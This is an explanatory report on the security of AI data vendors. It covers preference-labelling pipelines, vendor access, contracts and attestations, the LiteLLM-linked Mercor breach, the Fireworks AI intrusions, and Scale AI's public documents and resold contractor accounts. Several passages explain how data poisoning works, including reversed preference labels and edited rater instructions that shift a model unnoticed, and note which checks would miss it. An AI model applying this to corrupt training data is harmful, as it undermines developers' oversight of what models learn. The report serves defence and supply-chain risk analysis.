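# Security requirements for AI data vendors and their workers: contracts, vetting and regulation

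## Outside workers and vendors in the making of AI models

Data vendors supply AI developers with training data, human ratings and evaluation work, which they get mostly from remote contractors. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study by Oxford Economics, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the vendors' main customers. The study draws partly on data from Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, which hosts it on its website. Oxford Economics estimated the industry's worldwide revenue in 2024 at between $8.2 billion and $15.1 billion.

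Using data vendors gives outsiders access to the development pipeline, the chain of data, people, software and computers through which a developer trains, tests and releases a model. Outsiders can copy information the developer must share for the work, corrupt the work they return, or use the connection between the vendor and the developer to get further into the developer's systems. Developers and governments try to prevent this through security requirements for vendors, which include contract terms, checks on workers and legal rules.

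### One comparison, from the instructions to the training set

In much of the work, a worker reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers call the collected choices preference data and use them in training. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert gives an example in which two models each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and the audience has to choose between them. Developers collect choices like this because most people can pick the better poem, even though nobody can write down a formula for it.

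Suppose a developer finds that its model writes dull light verse. According to Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, published on a personal blog, someone must first turn this weakness into a task by deciding what to ask, what a good answer looks like and who is qualified to judge. The developer then has its model write pairs of poems and sends them to a vendor with instructions. RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of such data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and lists passing detailed instructions through intermediary firms among the difficulties. Up to this point, the developer can see everything and change everything except who will read the poems.

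For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a labelling platform supplied 3,603 people in five countries and set their pay, which ranged from $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. A vendor in this position sees the instructions, prompts, answers and workers' names. It can also drop, correct or replace judgments before delivering them.

The worker compares the poems on a platform, the software that displays each pair and records the worker's choice. The platform may belong to the vendor, the developer or another supplier, and its design determines how much it records. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators compared research reports by pressing one of two buttons and writing one to three sentences of justification, which the researchers kept for auditing but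 did not use for training. The guidelines encouraged annotators to spend ten to fifteen minutes on each pair, and the researchers flagged and resampled any pair that took less than three. The administrators of such a platform can read all of these records, and can usually change a stored choice or reassign an account.

Workers see less of a project than vendors do. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who took a job with Mercor, an expert-work vendor that has suffered a breach. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Several hundred people on her project were writing questions, ideal answers and criteria for judging answers. Managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for. Dias (2026), in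 *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found similar secrecy on platforms for small tasks, where projects run under nicknames and workers often sign non-disclosure agreements. A worker like Katya can change only her own entries, but she can copy anything that appears on her screen.

Other workers then review the results, the vendor delivers them, and the developer stores each comparison as a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. In the standard procedure, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, these records train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. In the usual formulation the reward model gives the two answers scores r(A) and r(B), and takes the probability that a person prefers A to be

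P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Each record that lists A as preferred raises the score r(A) relative to r(B). If someone has reversed the record, it lowers r(A) relative to r(B) instead, and no one can tell from the record alone that it was reversed.

To trace a problem in the data, the developer needs a provenance record, which shows where each piece of data came from, who made it and who changed it. Such a record can conflict with workers' privacy. The instructions for the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, for example, told annotators that the aim was data that nobody could trace back to an individual. A vendor can meet both needs by giving the developer worker numbers and keeping the names itself, but the developer then depends on the vendor to look up a name when something goes wrong.

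The large developers publish little about how they handle these matters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed Google's reports on its Gemini models and found no information on how Google trained or screened its labellers, only a general assurance that data collection met Google DeepMind's best practices. Google may well screen its labellers carefully, but outsiders cannot tell.

### Kinds of vendor and what each can reach

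Rating firms are only one part of the supply chain, and for some purposes not the most dangerous part.

| Kind of vendor | What it supplies | What it normally sees | Its usual connection to the developer's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling and expert-rating firms | Labels, comparisons, written answers, grading criteria | Instructions, prompts, unreleased model outputs | A labelling interface or a file transfer |
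| Makers of training environments | Simulated software or workplaces in which a model practises, with code that scores its attempts | The skills that the developer wants to improve, sometimes records of the model's attempts | Code that the developer runs on its own machines |
| Testing firms | Attempts to make a model fail or misbehave, and reports on the results | An unreleased model's behaviour, sometimes with safeguards switched off | An account through which testers query the model |
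| Software suppliers | Labelling tools, code libraries, log-in services | Whatever data passes through the product | Code or credentials inside the developer's network or the vendor's |

One firm may do the work described in several rows. Oxford Economics describes vendors that collect data, label it, help refine the model and then test it with simulated attacks.

The table does not include model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who has them can use to run the model. Most raters never handle the weights, and an ordinary rater account gives no access to them. But raters and their employers do see other valuable information. Buteau's list includes model failures, safety policies, evaluation targets and training priorities, sometimes for several competing developers at once. A developer that knew what a rival's unreleased model gets wrong and how the rival measures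 improvement could skip a good deal of research. Buteau cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale AI after Meta bought a large stake in it, because rival developers feared leaks of this kind.

### The size of the labour pools

A labour pool is the set of people a vendor can assign to a project, most of them remote and paid by the task or hour. Counts vary widely because they cover different groups. Mercor advertises more than five million experts, which presumably includes everyone with a profile. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* of October 2026 gives more than 100,000 freelancers, while 凤凰网 gives about 30,000 at work in a given week. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them based in the United States.

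Published figures for Surge AI, a competitor, conflict. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, citing Fast Company, puts the number of Surge's gig workers in the hundreds of thousands. Sacra's investor research report *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* estimates that Surge has about 50,000 expert contractors serving about twelve leading developers. The lower number may leave out generalists. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates. Prolific, which recruits people for model testing among other things, has about 200,000 active participants, according to Sacra's *Human Data Vendors as Infrastructure*.

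Adding these figures together would double-count workers, since many people register with more than one vendor. Oxford Economics adjusted for that and estimated that the industry provided earnings for nearly 200,000 people in the United States in 2024. It also surveyed 914 workers on Outlier, Scale's platform, and found that 94% had other professional or academic activities. A rater may well also have a log-in at a university, a law firm or another vendor. Buyers use many vendors too. Dias reports that SOMO, a Dutch non-profit organisation, traced at least 30 data work platforms that serve Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, with 18 suppliers for Amazon alone.

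The speed of hiring probably matters more for security than any of these totals. Katya's second offer from Mercor scheduled an induction call for 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening. Mercor had hired her before, so it may already have checked her. For a newcomer, 45 minutes would allow an automated identity check and little else. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a project whose workforce tripled soon after one contractor joined. It reports that candidates are usually interviewed on video by an AI avatar, which assesses how well they answer and speak. Identity verification, which establishes that a person is who they claim to be, and background screening, which checks criminal history, employment, education and sanctions lists, are separate steps. Mercor reports about 400 employees, or roughly one for every 75 people at work in a week, so it can hardly do much of this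 by hand.

### Three aims of attack

An attacker may target a vendor to steal the developer's secrets, corrupt its data, or get into its systems. The defenses against these attacks differ, so a vendor that is well protected against one may still be vulnerable to another.

The main measure against theft is least privilege, the practice of giving each person or account only the access that its task needs. A rater who sees only forty pairs of poems, under a project nickname, can leak only those. Vendors can add monitoring software or a remote desktop that blocks downloads, but neither stops a worker from photographing the screen. Screening keeps out some risky applicants, and confidentiality clauses deter people who have something to lose. But the clauses become less effective in ordinary work, because workers who cannot get help from the vendor will look for it elsewhere. Appen, one of the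 vendors, forbids workers to discuss confidential information outside its own channels, yet Dias was able to investigate the platforms by joining groups where workers help one another with task instructions.

None of this does much against data poisoning, the practice of adding material to training data to change how the resulting model behaves. A worker with a verified name and a clean record can still submit false labels. The useful measures apply to the data itself: mixing in items with known answers, giving the same item to several workers, limiting the speed of work, having the work independently reviewed, and keeping a provenance record so the developer can remove everything one account touched. Experiments with poisoned training data give some evidence of how much bad material an attack requires.

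Preference data is awkward to check in this way because it often has no right answer. The annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* were told to follow their own opinions, so an unusual pattern of choices could be what the researchers wanted. Careless work also looks much like sabotage. Brazilian workers who checked content for Meta through Appen had to review 40 posts an hour, and Dias found that they often used ChatGPT to classify them. An integrity check should catch this as well as deliberate sabotage.

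An attacker can enter the developer's systems with a stolen password, a hidden function in delivered code or a flaw in shared software, without ever dealing with a rater. Vetting workers therefore helps only when the attacker poses as one. The developer has to keep vendor accounts on a separate network, require two-factor authentication, issue credentials that expire quickly, and run delivered code in isolation before it reaches a training cluster. It also needs prompt notice of incidents at the vendor, because it cannot cancel a credential it does not know was stolen.

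### The instruments, and whom they bind

Developers impose most of these measures by contract. The agreement with a vendor can require screening, restrict access, and set both a deadline for reporting incidents and what the vendor owes if it fails to comply. A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. An audit right lets the developer inspect the vendor's records, systems or premises.

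Inspections take time and staff, and many customers instead accept a security attestation, which is an outside auditor's report or certificate on a company's controls. The two common ones are SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. An independent accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while for Type 2 the auditor tests whether they worked over a period, typically several months to a year. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certificate means an outside body found that the company's way of identifying and treating its risks met the standard.

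In both cases the company has a large say in the scope, so the audit may cover its offices and servers but leave out thousands of home laptops. Neither kind of auditor usually checks whether individual labels are honest, so an attestation is better evidence about theft and intrusion than about poisoning.

Governments can also use statutes and procurement conditions. A statute binds the companies it covers whether or not they agree to it, and a regulator or court can enforce it with penalties. A procurement condition is a term that a buyer, often a government, sets for doing business. A company can avoid it by giving up the sale, so these conditions give governments strong influence over firms that want public contracts but none over other firms.

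Under the legal rule of privity, a contract binds the parties to it and, with some exceptions, nobody else. Katya signed with Mercor, so Mercor's client could not ordinarily enforce against her any promises Mercor had made about her laptop or her discretion. The client's claim would be against Mercor, which would have to pursue Katya under their separate contract. The client could gain rights against workers by having each one sign a confidentiality agreement with it directly or, where the law allows, by having the vendor's contracts with its workers give the client a right to enforce them. Either would tend to reveal the client's identity, which vendors and developers often try to hide.

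If a flow-down clause works, it does so by making the vendor worry about its workers' conduct, since the vendor has assets and future business to lose. A worker may live abroad and own little that a court could seize. Laws on trade secrets and computer misuse can be enforced against workers directly, but only after the damage is done, and only if someone can identify the culprit and bring a case in a court with jurisdiction. The developer's quickest sanction against an individual rater is closing the rater's account. It can do this itself if it runs the platform, but otherwise it has to ask the vendor.

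## The Mercor breach and the risk of shared vendors

On 31 March 2026 Mercor, the vendor that had hired Katya, confirmed a security breach. It linked the breach to LiteLLM, a free program that companies use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor's customers included Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so an attack through one piece of downloaded software put three competing developers' projects at risk at once, without anyone having to pose as a rater or break into a developer's network.

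### How the attackers got in

The attack started further up the supply chain, when attackers tampered with Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM's programmers used to check their code for known weaknesses. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, list three mistakes that let the attack spread to LiteLLM. LiteLLM's build system, which tests the code and publishes new releases, fetched Trivy without specifying an exact version. It ran the scan in the same environment as every other step. It also kept permanent credentials for publishing releases in that environment, where any program could read them. The tampered scanner could therefore copy the credentials, and the attackers could use them to publish releases in LiteLLM's name.

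The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python software, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the attack on his blog that day, said they were available for "just a few hours". LiteLLM warns anyone who installed or upgraded the program before 16:00 UTC, by which time it and PyPI had deleted the packages. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its public source code, so reading that code before installing the package would not have revealed the attack.

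The malicious versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python processes every time it starts, so it could steal credentials even if nobody on that computer ever ran LiteLLM. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the release to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the code could spread through clusters of connected machines.

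Many companies install LiteLLM without choosing to, because another program they use depends on it. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made package were not affected, because that package specifies an exact version of everything it contains. If LiteLLM's account is right, Mercor or a program it used probably downloaded one of the two bad versions automatically.

CloudSEK, a security company, later counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations, according to CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026). An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), gives the same number, along with 434,000 software pipelines. These figures measure exposure, and an organisation may have installed the bad version and lost nothing, for instance because the machine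 held no useful credentials or because its staff replaced them in time.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor has confirmed little about the breach, and its public statements do not establish what the attackers took. It told Fortune and other outlets that it had suffered an incident connected with LiteLLM. Its spokesperson told The Record in a statement that the security team had "moved promptly to contain and remediate the incident" and that outside forensics experts were helping to investigate. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected.

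The larger claims come from Lapsus$, a hacking group that steals data and demands money for it. The group said it had taken about 4 terabytes, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which cites TechCrunch. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* breaks the claim down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of stored files, including video interviews and identity documents. The group offered the material for auction.

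TechCrunch saw a sample that included material referring to Mercor's internal messages and support tickets, and videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI systems talking with workers. The group therefore probably had some real Mercor data. The sample cannot confirm the total, though, and a group trying to sell stolen data has a reason to exaggerate.

The connection between the LiteLLM attack and the Mercor breach is also partly unexplained. Researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP, and SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* says it is unclear how Lapsus$ got its data. TeamPCP may have sold or passed on credentials that its code had collected, or Lapsus$ may have gained access independently. SANS Internet Storm Center treats the breach as a direct consequence of the LiteLLM attack, and Mercor's own statements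 also suggest this. But the public record does not establish which credential the attackers used at Mercor or what it gave them access to.

The developers' main concern is whether the attackers also got their data. Fortune said reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had leaked were unconfirmed. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* called it very likely that the theft had exposed customers' sensitive information, based on the messages and videos in the sample. This is a fair guess, since a vendor's staff discuss customers' projects in their messages. However, a message about a project can be anything from a question about pay to a full set of grading instructions, which would be far more valuable to a competitor.

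### How the customers and workers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor, WIRED first reported. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) and others repeated the news, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal later in April. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, a profile of Mercor in circulation by July, still described the suspension as indefinite. Whether the companies have since resumed work is unclear.

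OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated. Benzinga reported that OpenAI had ruled out any effect on its users' data but was still reviewing whether the breach had affected its proprietary datasets. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions an investigation at Anthropic too. Neither investigation's findings are publicly known.

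The different reactions are understandable, since both companies had to decide before they knew the facts. A pause stops new material from reaching a vendor that might still have an intruder in its systems, but it doesn't protect material the intruder has already copied. If Mercor had contained the breach, the pause gave Meta little extra security, though it may have given Meta bargaining power and time to find out more.

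Workers filed the first class actions in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 1 April, the day after Mercor's disclosure, and there were at least seven by 23 April, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). In one of the earliest, Gill v. Mercor, the plaintiff alleges that the breach affected more than 40,000 people, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That is more people than Mercor hired in all of 2025, so the figure, if correct, probably includes workers from earlier years or applicants who never worked for the company.

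The lawsuits mainly allege that Mercor collected sensitive information and failed to protect it. Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI models, and gave background checks to partners in violation of federal rules. Mercor told the Journal that it strongly disputed "the speculative claims in these lawsuits".

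El Cronista described several class actions as pending in California. Mercor may be able to move at least some of them out of court. ClaimsHero, a law firm seeking clients among the affected workers, cites an arbitration clause in Mercor's agreement with the workers and offers to bring individual claims under it. In a separate Texas case about whether Mercor wrongly classifies its workers as contractors, the company asked the judge in June to order arbitration, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026). If Mercor made the same request in the breach cases and won, the public would learn less about what happened, because arbitration is usually private, while a court case produces filings and sometimes a trial.

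Developers' claims against Mercor would rest on their contracts with the company, which are confidential. A developer that wants to know how the breach happened therefore needs a contractual right to the forensic findings, and cannot count on the workers' lawsuits to reveal them.

### What a certificate can show about downloaded software

LiteLLM, a program Mercor used, had obtained security certifications through Delve, a company that helps others prepare for security audits. Critics have accused Delve of falsifying evidence, which Delve denies. Mercor says it was not a Delve customer, so the dispute by itself gives no reason to doubt Mercor's own certifications. The complaint in Deboni v. Mercor names only Mercor, not LiteLLM or Delve, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

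If Delve did falsify evidence, the certificates were worthless. But even a careful audit of genuine evidence might not have prevented the attack.

An audit of LiteLLM might have helped a little. An auditor who tests access controls could well object to permanent publishing credentials in an environment that every program shares. An auditor is less likely to notice that the build system fetches the Trivy scanner without specifying its version, because a scanner is itself a security measure and would normally count in the company's favour. The audit would also have covered LiteLLM's controls, while the attack began with a fault in Trivy.

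A more basic limit is that an attestation covers a company's past controls and can't show a customer whether the particular file it is downloading is safe. On 24 March, a company could have held a truthful SOC 2 Type 2 report on LiteLLM and still downloaded the compromised version 1.82.7, because the attackers used real credentials to publish it through the real channel.

Checks on the file itself come closer to answering the question. One method uses a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anybody alters the file. A company can record the hash of a version it has examined and refuse to install anything that does not match. After the attack, LiteLLM computed the hash of each of its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, searched them for traces of the attack and compared their contents with the public source code. Anyone who had made the same comparison before installing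 the malicious versions would have found code that was not in the public source.

LiteLLM now also signs some of its packages with a cryptographic key, so that users can verify who released them. This would stop an attacker who has stolen only the publishing credentials, but not one who has also stolen the signing key or who adds malicious code to the source before LiteLLM signs the release.

A flow-down clause in a developer's contract with Mercor would bind nobody in the case of LiteLLM, because Mercor can download the software without signing a contract with anyone, and open-source licences usually exclude liability. The developer has to put the duty on Mercor itself, because Mercor decides what runs on its machines. Mercor's own attestation could then be useful evidence, provided its scope includes how Mercor selects, checks and updates outside software.

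### The records that vetting leaves behind

According to the Wall Street Journal's account, part of which the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre republished, the data allegedly exposed included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Vendors collect much of this data to vet and monitor their workers.

Those measures did not protect against this attack, because the attackers entered through software. The measures may well have made the harm worse. By the hackers' figures, the stored files that included interviews and identity documents made up nearly three-quarters of the stolen data. Video takes up a lot of space, so that share overstates the files' importance, but they are probably the most damaging part for many workers, who cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password.

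The harm can also spread to other vendors. Someone with a scan of a person's passport and a video of them speaking is well equipped to pass an identity check in that person's name. If thieves use stolen Mercor files this way, the material Mercor collected to vet its workers thoroughly will have weakened vetting at its competitors.

Screenshots also create a risk for the developer, because a screenshot taken while a rater works on an unreleased model's answers copies those answers. A vendor that takes screenshots to catch leaks therefore creates a second store of the developer's secrets, often with weaker protection than the labelling platform. Screenshots may also capture whatever else is open, such as a client's file from the law firm where the rater has a day job. If Mercor shared the screenshots with its clients, as plaintiffs allege and Mercor disputes, those developers also have copies.

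Vendors still have reason to vet people, because a vendor that checks nobody invites a different kind of attacker. Identity checks offer some protection against that attacker, but only if they are done properly. A developer that demands more vetting should also consider the risk of storing more records, and privacy law limits some of this collection. Often the vendor can keep the result of a check and delete the data used to make it.

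### Several customers, one supplier

A large shared vendor can afford a security team that ten small vendors could not, and a worker who has passed its checks need not repeat them for every project. But its customers all depend on the same defenses, so an attacker who gets past them once may reach several customers. Even if rival developers each negotiate a good contract with Mercor, the same mistake can harm them all at once.

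The breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 followed this pattern. Fireworks runs AI models for other companies and is not a data vendor, but some customers store datasets and model weights with it. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). Early that month, an attacker used an employee's valid credentials to enter its systems. Fireworks first reported that the attacker had reached stored secrets, such as those used in evaluation jobs, and that it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks later corrected this, saying the attacker had also reached datasets and incomplete models for a limited set of accounts.

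Uber was one of the customers that lost data. It learned of the incident on 9 October and immediately cut its connections to Fireworks, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. The attacker had already copied drivers' personal details, including the licence information of 7,870 people in three states alone. Fireworks' repairs included removing elevated privileges that accounts did not need, which suggests that it had not fully applied least privilege before the breach.

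A second intrusion followed on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Inc. Russia reports that the attack on Cursor, a maker of programming tools, began with an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks. The attacker then used credentials found in the exposed material to publish a malicious software extension. The attacker thus used Cursor's supplier to attack Cursor's own users, much as attackers had used Trivy to attack LiteLLM's. Customers can also lose confidential data when intruders are after something else. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost transcripts of customers' conversations with its AI, but according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, Fireworks believed the attackers wanted money and may have planned to sell access to AI models.

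AI developers also depend on shared vendors for testing. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, was the testing partner in incidents at several developers.

Developers may also share a weak point without knowing it. A company that spreads its work over three data vendors gains little protection against an attack like the one on LiteLLM if all three use LiteLLM. After a breach, Braintrust, which supplies tools for evaluating AI systems, had to warn customers to replace the AI service keys they had stored with it. A security executive quoted by SecurityWeek thought firms such as Cloudflare, Dropbox and Stripe had probably stored keys there. To find such overlaps, a developer has to ask each vendor which outside services and software hold its data or credentials, and compare the answers.

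### Terms that would have limited the damage

The simplest protection against the LiteLLM attack was to wait before installing new releases. A contract can require a vendor to specify the exact version and hash of every outside package, including indirect dependencies, and to wait some days before installing a new release. Even a one-day delay would have kept out the two versions that PyPI withdrew within hours. LiteLLM has since announced a similar waiting period for its own build system. A delay also holds back urgent fixes, so the contract needs to let a named person approve exceptions for them.

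Vendors can also reduce their risk by installing fewer software packages. In May 2026, another attack put malicious code into more than 170 packages, including one from the AI developer Mistral. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack, LiteLLM was not affected because it connects to Mistral's service directly and had never installed the package.

Some attacks will still succeed, and the damage then depends on what the stolen credentials give access to and how long they work. A vendor should therefore issue credentials that work for a single task and expire within minutes or hours, so that a thief can reach only one part of the system and has little time to do so. LiteLLM's publishing credentials were permanent and not limited to a single task. At Mercor, short expiry would have stopped the intruders if they came back days after 24 March with old credentials, but automated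 theft within the first hour might still have succeeded.

Separating customers' data limits the damage further. Each developer's instructions, model outputs and results should be stored separately and encrypted with separate keys, so that a credential for one developer's project cannot open another's. This costs more and will inconvenience staff who work on several projects. The separation must also cover the vendor's internal messages and support tickets, because people paste examples into them and discuss problems there. Part of the sample of Mercor data came from these messages and tickets, and separating data only on the labelling platform would not have protected it.

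Separating data by customer does little to protect workers' records, because one person may work for several customers and the vendor keeps a single file on that person. A contract should limit how long the vendor keeps each type of worker record. After a hiring decision, the vendor could delete the interview recording and the passport scan but keep the date, method and result of the check. It could delete screenshots after a few days unless somebody has opened an investigation. The developer needs the provenance record for as long as it uses the data, but that record need not contain faces. If a worker turns out to be an impostor a year later, these deletions will leave the vendor with less evidence of who the person was. For high-risk projects, a small encrypted archive, kept apart from the systems that staff use every day, may be a reasonable compromise.

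Finally, the parties should practise cutting the connection. The developer needs a list of every account, key and network link that the vendor holds, and someone on duty at any hour with the authority to close them. A drill will show whether the list is complete and how long the work takes. Among the Fireworks customers, Uber disconnected on the day it received notice. Fireworks detected the second intrusion on 24 October, but Cursor was still blocking the attacker's activity on 1 November, and Notion disconnected on 3 November. Fireworks may have caused part of that delay. A drill can shorten only the customer's part, so the contract's notice period has to limit the vendor's.

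A developer can also cut off a vendor more easily when it can manage without that vendor. After a breach at the analytics company Mixpanel in November 2025, OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its service and then ended the relationship, as ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports. OpenAI could do without web statistics for a while. It continued its work with Mercor during its investigation, perhaps because it judged the remaining risk small, but replacing thousands of specialists mid-project is also far harder than replacing an analytics tool. A developer that wants a cut-off to be a realistic option therefore needs to have a second vendor ready to take over or to decide in advance how long the work can stop.

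## Scale AI's open documents and the sale of contractor accounts

Scale AI, which owns the Outlier platform, kept project instructions in documents that anyone with the link could open, and workers have described doing its tasks through accounts that belong to other people. Neither problem required stolen credentials or tampered software, which the attack on Mercor depended on.

### What the open documents contained

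In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale was managing work for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). The journalists read thousands of pages in 85 documents, some labelled "confidential", and found that anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents.

At least seven of the files were instruction manuals for Google's work. They described weaknesses of Bard, as Google then called its chatbot, such as trouble with complex questions, and told contractors how to address them. Scale had tried to hide the customer's identity, but some files still carried Google's branding. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech and standards for how expressive it should sound. The xAI files covered at least ten projects. One of them, Project Xylophone, had 700 prompts meant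 to improve conversation on a wide range of topics. A competitor could have used the files to learn what each developer was trying to fix and how, although the Bard manuals were probably out of date by then.

Scale also exposed information about thousands of its own contractors. Spreadsheets listed their personal Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Others covered pay disputes and contractors whom Scale had banned by mistake. A list of approved contractors with their addresses would have helped someone who wanted to steal or buy a working account find people to target.

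Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that reposted a New York Post report, adds that there was no indication of a breach. This is only mildly reassuring, because people can read a document through a public link without signing in, so Scale may be unable to tell who read it.

Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid workers to save project materials on personal devices or in cloud storage that the platform does not manage. This rule could not have prevented the exposure, because Scale had made the documents public. A developer's contract therefore has to cover how the vendor handles instructions, as well as how workers do. It can require the vendor to restrict access to named accounts and to remove a worker's access when they leave the project.

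### Why editable instructions are a risk to the data

Raters comparing two poems about goldfish might have instructions to prefer the one with the more natural rhythm. If an outsider changed the instructions to prefer the longer one, honest raters who read the new version would start choosing longer poems, and the developer would train its model to write them. A single edit could therefore change the model as much as a large group of dishonest raters could.

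The usual checks would probably miss such an edit. A vendor that gives the same pair to several raters looks for disagreement, but these raters would agree because they follow the same document. Reviewers who use that document would approve their choices, and might even reject the work of a rater who still followed the old rule. Pairs with known answers would help if somebody had set the answers before the edit and stored them elsewhere, because raters would suddenly start getting those pairs wrong.

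There is no public evidence that anyone altered Scale's instructions. Workers would soon have questioned a crude change, and a manager can restore earlier versions in Google Docs. A false example in a long manual, or an added exception for one topic, would be harder to notice.

The vendor can prevent this with little effort by keeping one approved copy of the instructions that workers can read but not edit, and having a second person approve each change. It should also record which version a rater saw for each judgment. If that version turns out to be wrong, the developer can use the record to find and discard the affected judgments.

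### Spam on the Google project

Scale also had trouble controlling who worked on a Google project and what they submitted. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, describes internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained about "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme for training Google's AI systems. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with specialists, but according to the documents, contributors flooded it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot.

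A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that customers asked for people with certain degrees, but that nobody verified the degrees or ran background checks. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to one team at once. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid and that some returned after Scale had removed them. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT. Other memos told staff to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

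Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be partly right, since a company that was catching some of the spam would probably have memos about removing it. Nobody has published how much spam remained in the data that Google received, which would settle the matter. Landymore suggests that the spam might explain errors in Google's AI search summaries, but gives no evidence.

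Scale could close a spammer's account, but it couldn't reliably recognise the same person returning with another one. This problem is separate from the unverified degrees.

### AlgorithmWatch's undercover tests

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how two reporters for the non-profit posed as people on different sides of the trade to investigate where such accounts come from.

The reporters posed as "Bartolome", who had a Spanish phone number, and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members that offered Outlier accounts. "Felix", a man with a Kenyan number, wanted to open an account in the name of somebody in Spain. He began the application, and Outlier sent a confirmation message to the reporters' phone and then asked for a photo identity document. The reporters stopped there, so they did not find out whether Outlier would have approved the account. Felix claimed he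 got ten such accounts a day ready for work.

Bartolome then tried to buy an account. The seller, "Rehan", asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50. The reporters paid the first two sums but never received an account. Another member of the group invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud.

For the second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who advertised on Facebook for people to do Outlier tasks on his account in return for 40% of the earnings. A man in India replied by offering him an Indian account instead. The other six people Tudor spoke to were all from Kenya. One showed him a Canadian account and said its owner gave him half the pay. Another sent images from an Italian account, with dates and project names. A third, "Mugo", said he managed a team of workers but that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

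Most of this comes from people trying to make a sale or get work, who had reason to exaggerate. The images are better evidence that workers use other people's accounts, although AlgorithmWatch does not report that Outlier confirmed the images. They are also a small leak, because a worker sent project names to a stranger to win a job.

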